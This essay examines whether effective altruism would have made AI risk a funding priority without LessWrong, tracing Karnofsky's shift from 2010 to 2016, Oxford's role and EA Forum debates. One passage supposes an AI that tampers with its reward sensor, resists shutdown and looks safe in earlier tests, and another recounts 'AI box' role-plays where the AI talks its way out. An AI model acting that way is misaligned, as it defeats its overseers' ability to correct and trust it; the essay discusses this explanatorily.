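# Would effective altruism have prioritized AI risk without LessWrong?

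## The question, the people and the dates

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to find, fund and carry out the work that does the most good. It focused at first mainly on global poverty, but since the mid-2010s it has also spent heavily on reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe for humanity. LessWrong is an online forum on rationality that opened in 2009 around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing since 2001 about how to build a "friendly" AI. The two communities have long shared many members, so effective altruism may owe some of its interest in AI to LessWrong. The question is whether it would have made the same commitment, at the same time and on the same scale, if LessWrong and its community had never existed.

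One funder's change of course illustrates the question. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on AI. In May 2016 he announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, would make potential risks from advanced AI a major priority that year.

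The reversal is somewhat smaller than it looks. Karnofsky turned down an organization in 2012, but in the same post he called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy". Two years earlier, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had written of "enormous risks and upsides" from AI. Still, the change was large. In 2011 he was thinking about the Singularity Institute mostly in his free time. By 2016, Open Philanthropy was committing more senior staff time to AI risk than to any of its other causes, as Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

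### The organizations and the money

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell in 2007 to research charities full time. Another strand of the movement came out of moral philosophy. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out that if he kept to a student's budget through a professor's career, his donations could cure about 42,000 people of blindness. In November 2009 he, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members commit a substantial part of their income to effective charities. In 2011 seventeen people voted on a name for an umbrella charity that would cover Giving What We Can and a careers project, 80,000 Hours. They chose "Centre for Effective Altruism", and "effective altruism" later became the name of the movement. Ord had started from arguments like Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine,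 which had nothing to do with LessWrong, so some such movement would probably have existed without the blog. It is less clear whether that movement would have gone far beyond global poverty.

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with a few dozen authors, though the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, and his old posts became its first content. Besides helping readers improve themselves, he wanted to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, and to find and train new researchers, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The people and groups that formed around the two sites, online and in person, are usually called the "rationalist community".

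Yudkowsky's nonprofit is older than either blog. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its stated mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was the academic counterpart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 as a research group to study large questions about humanity's future. Its seed money came from the technology writer James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, and had no connection with the rationalists. *The Misfit Prodigy* reports that a small portion of the gift went to Bostrom. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the school's direct funding to 2012. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

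Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna. Together they founded a charitable foundation called Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, so the older name is the right one for the events of the 2010s. When it announced the change, it said it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving 2025).

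Karnofsky later wrote a long account of how his views had changed, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and summarized it on the organization's blog in September 2016. In it, he uses "effective altruism community" specifically for people he had not first met as donors to GiveWell or promoters of its work. The writings he most associated with them were posts on Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong, so when he credits effective altruists with an early insight about AI, he is in good part crediting rationalists.

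### The order of events

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his first paper on existential risks | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste" | Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford | Future of Humanity Institute |
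| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias starts | Overcoming Bias |
| 2007 | GiveWell starts; Karnofsky first meets people from the Overcoming Bias circle | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens | LessWrong |
| November 2009 | Giving What We Can launches | EA Forum |
| June 2010 | Karnofsky writes that AI carries enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute is not a strong opportunity for donors | GiveWell |
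| 2011 | GiveWell and Good Ventures become partners | EA Forum |
| September 2011 | GiveWell announces GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of cause | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky declines to recommend the Singularity Institute | Karnofsky |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| January 2014 | Karnofsky's team begins a first, shallow investigation of AI risk | Open Philanthropy |
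| 2014 | Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence* | EA Forum |
| 2014 | GiveWell Labs becomes the Open Philanthropy Project | EA Forum |
| 2015 | AI researchers and others meet in Puerto Rico to discuss the risks | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy co-funds a round of AI safety research grants | Open Philanthropy |
| 6 May 2016 | Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority | Karnofsky |

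Bostrom's first papers on existential risk, the founding of FHI and Karnofsky's first meetings with this circle all came before LessWrong opened, so the forum cannot have caused any of them. But this doesn't rule out the influence of the blog and personal ties that preceded the forum. Overcoming Bias was already running when Karnofsky met Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who went on to write papers with Bostrom. Some of the personal ties were older than the blog. Yudkowsky ran "AI box" experiments, role-plays in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into letting it out. Shulman was the gatekeeper in one of these in August 2005, and he let the AI out.

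The first investigation came in 2014, seven years after the 2007 meetings. Hearing the argument early was not enough to move Karnofsky, though it may still have been necessary. LessWrong's activity peaked in 2011–13 and fell to a low in 2016–17, so any influence it had on the 2016 funding decision probably came through people and ideas that had already left the site.

### What the funders were deciding about

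Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. This includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose the chance of a much better civilization. Karnofsky recalled that in his early years of knowing about the idea, he thought it meant only human extinction and did not know whether any realistic threat of that kind existed.

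The concern about AI comes from the value alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Designers give the machine a formal version of their goal, which can differ from what they intended. Karnofsky illustrated this with a program that learns to play Atari games by finding which controller inputs raise its "reward", the game score. This works very well inside the game. A far more capable system acting outside a game could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always showed the highest value, and then avoid being switched off. This would be a correct solution to the task as written, but almost certainly not what anyone wanted. The system might do this only once it had enough skill and data, so it could look safe in every earlier test.

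Open Philanthropy judged this cause, like its others, by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money it already attracts, on the reasoning that an extra dollar goes further where few others give. Tractability is how much more progress philanthropic funding could bring about.

In 2016, Karnofsky's case for the importance of AI rested on transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10 percent or more, with only moderate confidence, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. On neglectedness, he knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the risks except Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory.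 Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because work done decades ahead of a technology can easily prove useless.

Removing LessWrong would presumably affect each of these criteria differently. The importance of AI risk would not change, since it depends on the technology. The cause would look more neglected, because most of the few organizations working to reduce the risks had ties to effective altruism, and some might not have existed. For the same reason, it would look less tractable, since a funder persuaded of the danger would have found fewer people to pay.

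### Three histories without LessWrong

"No LessWrong" can mean at least three things, and two people who disagree about the answer may simply have different ones in mind.

In the narrow case, *without the website*, LessWrong never opens, but the people and their earlier writings remain. Yudkowsky keeps his place on Overcoming Bias and SL4, the mailing list he created around 2001, and Karnofsky still meets Vassar and Shulman in 2007. Future effective altruists also have Felificia, a forum for utilitarians where Ord, MacAskill and Shulman were all active at some point. What disappears is LessWrong's own activity from 2009 onward, including a contest it held in late 2010 for the best article on efficient charity. That contest was one of several developments that led Karnofsky to associate this circle more strongly with altruism.

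In the main case, *Without the community*, neither Overcoming Bias nor LessWrong ever gains a following, and the Singularity Institute stays small and obscure. Bostrom still has his papers and his Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and GiveWell still has its donors, but no crowd of readers repeatedly asks GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. This case removes the readers and keeps FHI, although FHI was connected to both sites. A November 2006 blog note, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*, introduced Overcoming Bias as part of FHI and named Bostrom among the people launching it, and LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists FHI as an affiliate of both sites.

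The widest case, *Without Yudkowsky's work*, also removes his writings and the Singularity Institute. Even then, the worry about machines that people cannot control would survive, since the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published on it in 1960 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. It is harder to say how much of Bostrom's later work on AI would survive, because he and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited.

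The case without the community deserves the most attention because the other two are poor tests. Removing only the website leaves most of the early ties in place. Removing Yudkowsky's work takes away both a set of ideas and the readers who spread them, so if the outcome changed, we would learn little about which of the two had mattered.

### Four outcomes

Any of these histories could differ from the real one in whether effective altruists take up AI risk, when they do so, how much money they spend on it and what kind of work they fund. A history could differ in some of these ways but not others.

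The answer to *whether* should be yes only if the counterfactual history contains something comparable to what actually happened, when the movement's largest funder made AI risk a major priority. A stray grant is too low a bar, because some effective altruist would surely have paid for something to do with AI over a decade or two.

The date for comparison is 2016, or 2015 if one counts from the first grants. Coefficient Giving uses the earlier date when it says its AI safety work began seven years before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought the subject to almost everyone's notice. A movement that took up AI risk only then would still have prioritized it eventually, but without those seven years of building a field. Without LessWrong, the date could also have been earlier. Karnofsky remembered MIRI's staff and supporters as having unrealistic plans and an unrealistic view of their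 own abilities, which had strengthened his doubts about their ideas, so other advocates might have persuaded him sooner.

*How much money* has to be judged from what Open Philanthropy spent after the 2016 announcement. In the announcement, Karnofsky described the commitment mainly in staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make. Moskovitz's wealth came from technology companies and would have existed in all three histories. It is much less certain who would have advised him and Tuna about AI.

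*What kind of work* is the outcome easiest to overlook in a simple yes or no answer. In 2016 Karnofsky distinguished three kinds of AI risk: accidents, in which a capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend; misuse by authoritarians or terrorists; and wider effects such as lost jobs and greater inequality. He expected to concentrate on accidents and misuse and was less inclined to work on the economic effects. A funder who had come to AI through labour economists might have started in the same year and spent the same sum, but on retraining displaced drivers.

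## Four answers and what each assumes about causes

People who know both communities have argued for years about whether effective altruism needed LessWrong in order to prioritize AI risk. Some think it did. Others think Bostrom and his colleagues in Oxford would have been enough. A third view is that progress in AI would by now have persuaded any group that wanted to do good on a very large scale. A fourth is that it is a mistake to ask whether LessWrong or the Oxford group was responsible, because both grew out of the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life.

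These answers conflict less than they appear to, because they use different ideas of what a cause is and some are about different years.

### The exchange of December 2025

Three of the four answers appeared on the EA Forum on 8 December 2025. Three days earlier, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard had urged effective altruists to rethink their belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, may be close. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05 percent. One commenter suggested that the real problem might be that effective altruists had reasoned less carefully about AI since ChatGPT, which would not necessarily mean they had chosen the wrong cause. Bouchard replied that both worries called for re-examining the whole argument, and then discussed who was at fault.

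Bouchard wrote that "a large part of the blame" lay with LessWrong and with the effective altruists who had let the two communities mix. Bouchard argued that LessWrong teaches its readers to distrust universities, mainstream science and journalism, and to treat Yudkowsky as the authority instead, and that effective altruists who picked up this habit now accept work that falls far short of serious scholarship. Bouchard's examples were "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner whose graphs Bouchard considers made up, and AI 2027, a forecast written as a scenario.

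This is a complaint about standards of evidence. It does not imply that effective altruists would have ignored AI risk had they never met LessWrong, and Bouchard did not claim that. Bouchard allowed that if the community threw out the weak work and started again, it might reach a similar estimate of the risk and spend a similar amount on it. Bouchard also accepted that the diagnosis might be wrong. The only history in the comment is Bouchard's memory of arguing in the main effective altruism Facebook group around 2016 that MIRI was wasting its time on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, when machine learning was producing much better results. Bouchard persuaded nobody. So MIRI apparently had defenders among effective altruists around the time of Open Philanthropy's announcement, but they may have had no part in the decision.

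David Mathers answered about an hour later. He had been a member of Giving What We Can in Oxford while effective altruism was taking shape there, and sometimes talked to the people running things. He thought the movement's focus on AI came largely from Bostrom, who knew MacAskill and Ord when they were founding it and had a big influence on their ideas. Mathers remembered people in Oxford discussing AI as a serious contender for the best cause "as early as at least 2014", and maybe a bit before. They were in touch with people from LessWrong, but he doubted they had got the idea there and thought Bostrom's institute, which was "just down the corridor", was a more likely source.

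Mathers's memory carries some weight because he was there, but 2014 is too late to show that Oxford was independent of LessWrong. LessWrong had passed its peak by then, and *Superintelligence* came out that year. Someone in Oxford who brought up AI over lunch in 2014 could have got the idea from Bostrom, from LessWrong or from both, and might not have known which. A memory from before Overcoming Bias would be much better evidence, but Giving What We Can did not exist then, so no early member can supply one. Only Bostrom's own work from that earlier period could show that Oxford was independent.

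In an edit to his comment, Mathers explained that "they" meant some people in Oxford whose names he had forgotten, and that he did not know when MacAskill and Ord first dealt with anyone from LessWrong. He also granted that Yudkowsky might have influenced Oxford through Bostrom, since the two were always interacting and it is hard to know which way the influence ran. If ideas passed from Yudkowsky to Bostrom and then to MacAskill and Ord, Yudkowsky may still have been necessary to Oxford's interest in AI, even though Bostrom was its immediate source.

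Mathers also argued that Oxford's view of AI differed from LessWrong's, which is stronger evidence than his recollection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill still thought AGI might be more than fifty years away, though it might also come within fifty or even twenty. He cited an Open Philanthropy report's guess of an 8 percent chance by 2036. Mathers observed that many people on LessWrong regard twenty years as a long time to wait. He saw a divide between people who strongly believe that AGI is imminent, for reasons that come from LessWrong, and people who back AI safety as a long shot with a very large benefit if it succeeds. Philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute have defended such long shots in leading journals.

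Oxford's lower confidence is some evidence that it didn't copy its view from LessWrong, although a group can easily borrow a worry and hold it less confidently. The argument is more useful when applied to funders. Karnofsky's 2016 case rested on a modest probability, so he could make AI risk a major priority without the certainty that Mathers associates with LessWrong.

Even if Mathers is right about where Oxford's interest came from, he was describing what happened, and the question is what would have happened without LessWrong. Suppose a house has two smoke alarms and the one in the kitchen wakes the family. The alarm in the hall is a backup cause if it would have woken them anyway. The kitchen alarm did wake them, but removing it would have changed nothing. Likewise, LessWrong could have persuaded many effective altruists whom Oxford would otherwise have persuaded a little later. But a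 hall alarm wired through the kitchen one would fail if the kitchen alarm were removed, so Oxford counts as a backup only if it could have persuaded them without LessWrong.

Linch, another commenter, thought Mathers and Bouchard were answering the wrong kind of question. Linch argued that effective altruists believe AGI is reasonably likely mainly because the best available evidence supports it. Explaining that belief by its history, in Linch's view, is like explaining why Google sells advertisements by recounting how it bought the advertising company DoubleClick. The economics of internet search favour advertising so heavily that Google would probably have sold advertisements without that purchase.

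Mathers conceded part of this. Like Bouchard, he had assumed that the belief needed a sociological explanation, and he meant only that the explanation should give less credit to LessWrong, which he still called "undoubtedly important". Linch then argued that even if effective altruists had ignored AI and never come across LessWrong or Bostrom, it was implausible that people with their ambitions and habits of mind would still not think AI a big deal in 2025. "AI is just a big thing in the world that's growing fast," Linch wrote, and thought the argument held even if the belief eventually turns out to be false.

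This answer assumes that groups with different histories converge on the same belief because they have the same evidence. Astronomers in different countries who have never corresponded, for example, will agree on the date of an eclipse. If AI risk is now like that, no particular forum or institute matters much to whether people take it seriously.

Bouchard replied that Linch had confused whether a belief is true with how someone came to hold it. A person can believe in evolution because it is true and also because she learned about it in biology class, but only the class explains how she came to believe it. Bouchard also denied that the graphs Linch had in mind show what effective altruists take them to show.

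Bouchard is right on the first point. People can take years to accept a true belief that they would act on, as Karnofsky did with AI. Linch's claim is also explicitly about 2025, so it could be correct even if effective altruism without LessWrong would have missed AI risk in 2016, when there was far less public evidence and ChatGPT was more than six years away. Linch seemed to accept something like this, writing that a movement that had not "woken up" to AI before ChatGPT would probably be more confused today. Without LessWrong and Oxford, it might have a stronger wing in favour of speeding AI up, or it might be warier of the large AI companies and put more money into public campaigns to pause or stop AI. So Linch is fairly confident that effective altruists would care about AI by 2025, but leaves open when they would have started and what kind of work they would do.

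LessWrong may also have contributed to AI progress itself. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes a LessWrong comment, attributed to "habryka, Ben Pace", on the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the comment, ideas about AI alignment, effective altruism and the rationalist community played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of all three companies and had a large effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive. If that is right, AI would have progressed more slowly without LessWrong, and the facts on which Linch relies would have reached effective altruists later. The comment doesn't separate the three influences or quantify them, so LessWrong's share is unknown. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so only DeepMind and OpenAI could have influenced a decision made in 2016.

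### The case that LessWrong was needed

A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Bouchard never quite claimed that LessWrong was one. The essayist Gwern came much closer in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022). Garfinkel had warned against relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's forecasts, given predictions such as Yudkowsky's that his own team would be able to develop AGI before 2010. Gwern replied that Yudkowsky had created the field of AI safety, that everyone else was downstream of him, and that *Superintelligence* was "Eliezer with the serial numbers filed off and an Oxford logo added".

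The argument behind the joke is that Yudkowsky was at first almost the only person who took the danger seriously, and that by 2022 researchers at a dozen organizations did, including FHI and Open Philanthropy. Gwern infers from this order of events that the later people depended on Yudkowsky, but FHI fits that inference poorly because it had its own founder and its own money.

Gwern's claim is also about Yudkowsky, so it mainly concerns the widest counterfactual, the one without his work. Bostrom could have learned a great deal from Yudkowsky on mailing lists and in person, without a forum with thousands of readers. Anyone who thinks the community was necessary has to explain what those readers added.

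In *EAs underestimate uncertainty in cause prioritisation* (2022), the Forum user freedomandutility asked readers to imagine 100 different timelines in which effective altruism emerged and to consider how similar its priorities would be in each. Freedomandutility expected founder effects, meaning that a cause with a strong advocate early in the movement would probably be larger now than it ought to be. Thomas Kwa replied the same day, 23 August 2022, that he thought effective altruism fails to take AI risk seriously in many of the timelines, which he considered a big loss.

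Kwa's reasoning has two steps, which he worked through for animal welfare. First, there have to be enough utilitarian philosophers or animal rights activists around for the movement to start discussing whether factory farming might be an atrocity. After that, the outcome depends on how well its members think. The same model fits AI. LessWrong readers could have kept the idea of AI risk in circulation until funders were ready to judge it, and even excellent reasoners would not help if nobody raised the question with them. But Kwa added that a successful movement should be able to make up for some founder effects by thinking well.

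There are two reasons not to read Kwa's "many" as an estimate of what would have happened without LessWrong. First, everything can vary in his 100 timelines, including the influence of philosophy, philanthropy and politics, so effective altruism may miss AI risk in some of them because Bostrom went into another field or no donor like Moskovitz appeared. Second, Kwa wrote in 2022 that effective altruism had come to take AI risk seriously only "in the last few years", so he may have had in mind a broader change among members that came after Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016.

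Another comment under freedomandutility's post suggests why a modest influence could have had large effects. Karthik Tadepalli imagined effective altruists who all think there is a 30 percent chance that AI is the best area to work in, a 20 percent chance each for biosecurity, animal welfare and global development, and a 10 percent chance for everything else. Ideally their careers would be spread in about those proportions. But each person has only one career and picks the likeliest area, so all of them go into AI. By the same logic, if they gave AI only a 15 percent chance, none of them would. Tadepalli noted that differences in people's talents soften this effect. Still, if AI was near the top of the ranking and LessWrong shifted opinion by only a few percentage points, it could have greatly changed the number of people working on AI. Large funders can divide their money, so the effect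 on grants would presumably be weaker.

A weaker version of the view is that LessWrong mainly affected how people worked on AI. In *evalu's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer evalu can "easily imagine" a world in which people still take up AI safety, but the smart and passionate ones follow whatever ideas spread best, avoid conflict with their allies and are too panicked to think carefully. Evalu credits Yudkowsky and his early companions with preventing this by tying AI safety to rationalism. One commenter agreed in general but pointed out that effective altruists and GiveWell had brought a careful culture of their own, which would have been present in any of the counterfactuals considered here. Evalu and Bouchard both think LessWrong shaped how effective altruists reason about AI, but they disagree about whether it made the reasoning better or worse.

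### A shared root

*My recollection of how this all got started*, written by someone who has spent more than twenty years around these groups, begins the story of LessWrong, AI safety and effective altruism in the late 1990s, on a mailing list called "extropians". Extropians were transhumanists who were particularly optimistic about technology, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to the list then. The account describes this as one facet of the history, so it is weak evidence about anyone else's path. But it helps explain how the two men came to be arguing with each other about superintelligent machines before either had an institute or a forum, a connection that the rivalry between Oxford and LessWrong obscures.

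If that is where the concern began, Oxford's and LessWrong's views on AI have a common cause, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that others would have reached the same conclusion. Agreement between two scholars who worked separately would be stronger evidence than agreement between two members of one mailing list. This weakens the claim that any thoughtful group of altruists in the early 2000s was bound to think of AI risk.

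A shared origin doesn't show that LessWrong was necessary, and may even suggest that it wasn't. The Oxford group and LessWrong both grew out of the mailing list, so the Oxford group could have survived without LessWrong, provided it did not draw on LessWrong after the two split. Bostrom would have kept what he learned in the 1990s even if Overcoming Bias had never found readers. Someone can therefore accept the fourth answer and still think that Oxford would have been enough in the history without the community. The history without Yudkowsky's work is harder to judge, because he took part in the mailing list.

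The concern may have roots beyond one mailing list. In a 20 December comment on Bouchard's post, Denkenberger traced his own interest in existential risk largely to Ray Kurzweil's popular 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil gave a planet at Earth's stage of computing a better than even chance of surviving, and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The book had nothing to do with LessWrong, but Kurzweil is also a transhumanist.

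### Rules for imagining a different past

Historians who take counterfactuals seriously try to limit what they change, because anyone can invent a past that gives the answer they want. They usually make the smallest plausible change that removes the cause, keep everything that had happened up to that point, and follow the consequences only as far as the known facts about the people involved support. Kwa's 100 timelines differ because they restart the whole movement and let chance affect every part of it.

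Removing only the website would be the smallest change, but the rule also requires us to let people react. Without the website, Yudkowsky would very probably have tried a book, another blog or a different forum. In April 2003 he had told the SL4 mailing list that a lack of people was blocking his project and that he was thinking of writing a book on rationality to attract them. Removing the community is a more useful change, and it requires nothing unusual to happen, since most blogs find few readers.

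A second check comes from the study of multiple discovery, cases where several people reach the same idea independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out natural selection. Darwin had held the idea for about twenty years without publishing it in full when Wallace sent him an essay on it in 1858. If either had died young, we can be fairly sure that biology would still have had the theory. When only one person has had an idea, we have much less reason to think that someone else would have come up with it.

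Even in this famous case the discoveries were not fully independent, because both men, though they worked independently of each other, had read Thomas Malthus on population and credited him with the decisive hint. Anyone using multiple discovery as evidence therefore has to check who published first, who was in contact with whom, and what they had all been reading. The same three checks apply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

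Wiener and Good both gave early warnings about uncontrollable machines, so the worry qualifies as a multiple discovery. This supports the view that somebody would have had the idea much more than the view that somebody would have funded it. No large philanthropist made AI risk a major priority in the decades after Good's article, so the idea could evidently exist in print for a long time without leading to a commitment like Open Philanthropy's.

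### How much depends on independence

A toy example with invented numbers shows why people who agree about most of this history can still disagree about the answer.

Suppose effective altruism had three routes to a major commitment to AI risk by 2016 that did not run directly through LessWrong. Bostrom and Oxford might have persuaded its leaders (a probability of 0.6), funders might have decided to prioritize AI risk through their own research (0.4), or visible progress in AI might have been enough (0.3). If the routes are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.83.

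This assumes that the three routes would have had the same chances without LessWrong. Suppose instead that LessWrong helped each of them, by supplying Bostrom with ideas, Karnofsky with contacts and the AI companies with founders or funders, and that removing it halves each route's chance of success, to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. The chance that all three fail is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 0.48, so the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 52 percent. Two people who accept the same starting figures could end up 31 points apart solely because one of them thinks the routes relied on LessWrong.

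The routes can also depend on one another. If Karnofsky would have been persuaded only after *Superintelligence* had made the subject respectable, his research would not have made up for a failure of the Oxford route. In the extreme case, the two weaker routes succeed only when Oxford's does, so they add nothing to the total.

| | Routes independent of one another | Weaker routes succeed only if Oxford's does |
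|---|---|---|
| Removing LessWrong leaves each chance unchanged | 83% | 60% |
| Removing LessWrong halves each chance | 52% | 30% |

For 2025, Linch would presumably put the chance that AI progress alone persuades effective altruists at 0.9 or higher. With 0.9 in place of 0.3, and the other two routes at half strength, the total is still 94 percent, so it hardly matters how much Oxford owed to LessWrong. The claim about the AI companies that Marginal Revolution quoted could matter more. If removing LessWrong also halved the chance that AI progress would persuade effective altruists, the total would fall to 69 percent.

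For 2016, the Oxford route matters most. Removing it while leaving the other two unchanged lowers the chance from 83 to 58 percent, compared with 72 percent if the funders' own research is removed and 76 percent if AI progress is. This is partly because the example gives Oxford the best odds, but most people who think effective altruism could have managed without LessWrong would do the same, so their view depends on Bostrom's work having been largely his own.

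## Documents of the time: GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, 2007 to 2012

Without LessWrong, effective altruism might have come to AI through Oxford, or through a funder who worked out its importance for himself. Karnofsky wrote a good deal about AI between 2010 and 2012, before anyone knew that he would later make it a priority, so hindsight cannot have influenced what he wrote. He wrote his account of the 2007 meetings with Vassar and Shulman years later, and the record made at the time starts in June 2010.

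### The blog post of June 2010

By then several people had asked GiveWell what it thought of the Singularity Institute. On GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky acknowledged the risks but doubted that the institute was a good place to donate. He also wrote that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, and that his "only knowledge of this issue" came from reading LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar, by then the institute's president.

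That admission is probably the best evidence from these years that the community mattered. A future funder of AI safety accepted that the stakes were enormous, and by his own account he had heard about them only from rationalists and the people who blogged alongside them. This doesn't rule out that he could have heard about them from someone else. Some of what he read on Overcoming Bias may also have come from Bostrom or Hanson rather than Yudkowsky.

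Karnofsky explained why he held back in the comments under the post. In August a reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether even a small reduction in existential risk would beat the best charity for people alive today, at least for anyone who cares about total welfare. Karnofsky agreed with this as literally stated, but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities. He wrote that a project that cut the chance of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would be worth a lot of investment, but that he hadn't heard of any project that he believed would do more for human survival than ordinary good works. It also bothered him that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

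Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy graduate student, pressed him with a comparison to voting. A vote in an American swing state has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by 1 percent would lower the risk by one in a billion on average, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that.

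Karnofsky replied that he objected to cases in which he had no sense of the probability at all, only a story with a huge payoff attached. Small probabilities alone did not trouble him, and he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the numbers. He called the cases he objected to Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your money and promises an astronomical reward. However little you believe the stranger, he can keep raising the reward until a simple calculation favors paying. Karnofsky could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any particular threshold, so he thought giving to it would be the same mistake as paying the stranger.

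Beckstead drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit for his argument about voting, so GiveWell was already getting reasons from academic philosophy to care about existential risk. But he made the argument under a post that Karnofsky had written about the Singularity Institute because readers kept asking about it.

### Two conversations in 2011

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship program, and some of his colleagues. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky was turning his LessWrong essays into two books on rationality. Shulman and his colleague Anna Salamon were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications.

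Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do substantially more. Its representatives replied that it had no immediate plans for more funding, though a team to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. So he had no funding request to refuse at that point. In January 2012 he added, in a comment on his 2010 post, that the institute had since implied it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

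In the interview he accepted more of the institute's case than he had in 2010. He agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a friendly AI, if somebody could build it first, would be "astronomically beneficial". But he doubted that the institute's work would help achieve this. He gave his own intuitions little weight because he knew so little about AI research, and looked to people who should know more. The famous ones mostly seemed to ignore the institute's arguments, and the people he knew who were best placed to judge shared his doubts.

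Karnofsky therefore wanted achievements that an outsider could recognize, such as patents, publications or products that sold. If the institute had unusual insight into intelligent machines, he thought, it should be able to build something harmless and useful along the way, like better translation software. The institute's representatives worried that any knowledge useful for building AGI might help someone build a dangerous AGI. Karnofsky wasn't convinced, but both sides agreed that the institute needed to prove itself.

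When Karnofsky mentioned the lack of endorsements, they named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor. Karnofsky thought talking with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then argued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) made the exchange public.

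Tallinn estimated a double-digit percentage chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone. He compared humanity's situation to defusing a bomb and thought it should do everything it could. Amodei doubted that the comparison fitted at all, since the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought that people who knew nothing about bombs were unlikely to think of anything that would help the bomb squad, and should work on other important problems.

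Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed less about timing. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky answered that this didn't sound unreasonable and wasn't a key point between them. His 2016 case would rely on a very similar figure for transformative AI. AGI and transformative AI are defined differently, and finding a number not unreasonable is weaker than believing it. Even so, thinking AI was too far away does not seem to have been his reason for holding back in 2011.

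Most of the emails concern what kind of machine an AGI would be. Karnofsky imagined a program that would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes against its user's goal and report the best action. He called it a "Google Maps AGI", because Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car.

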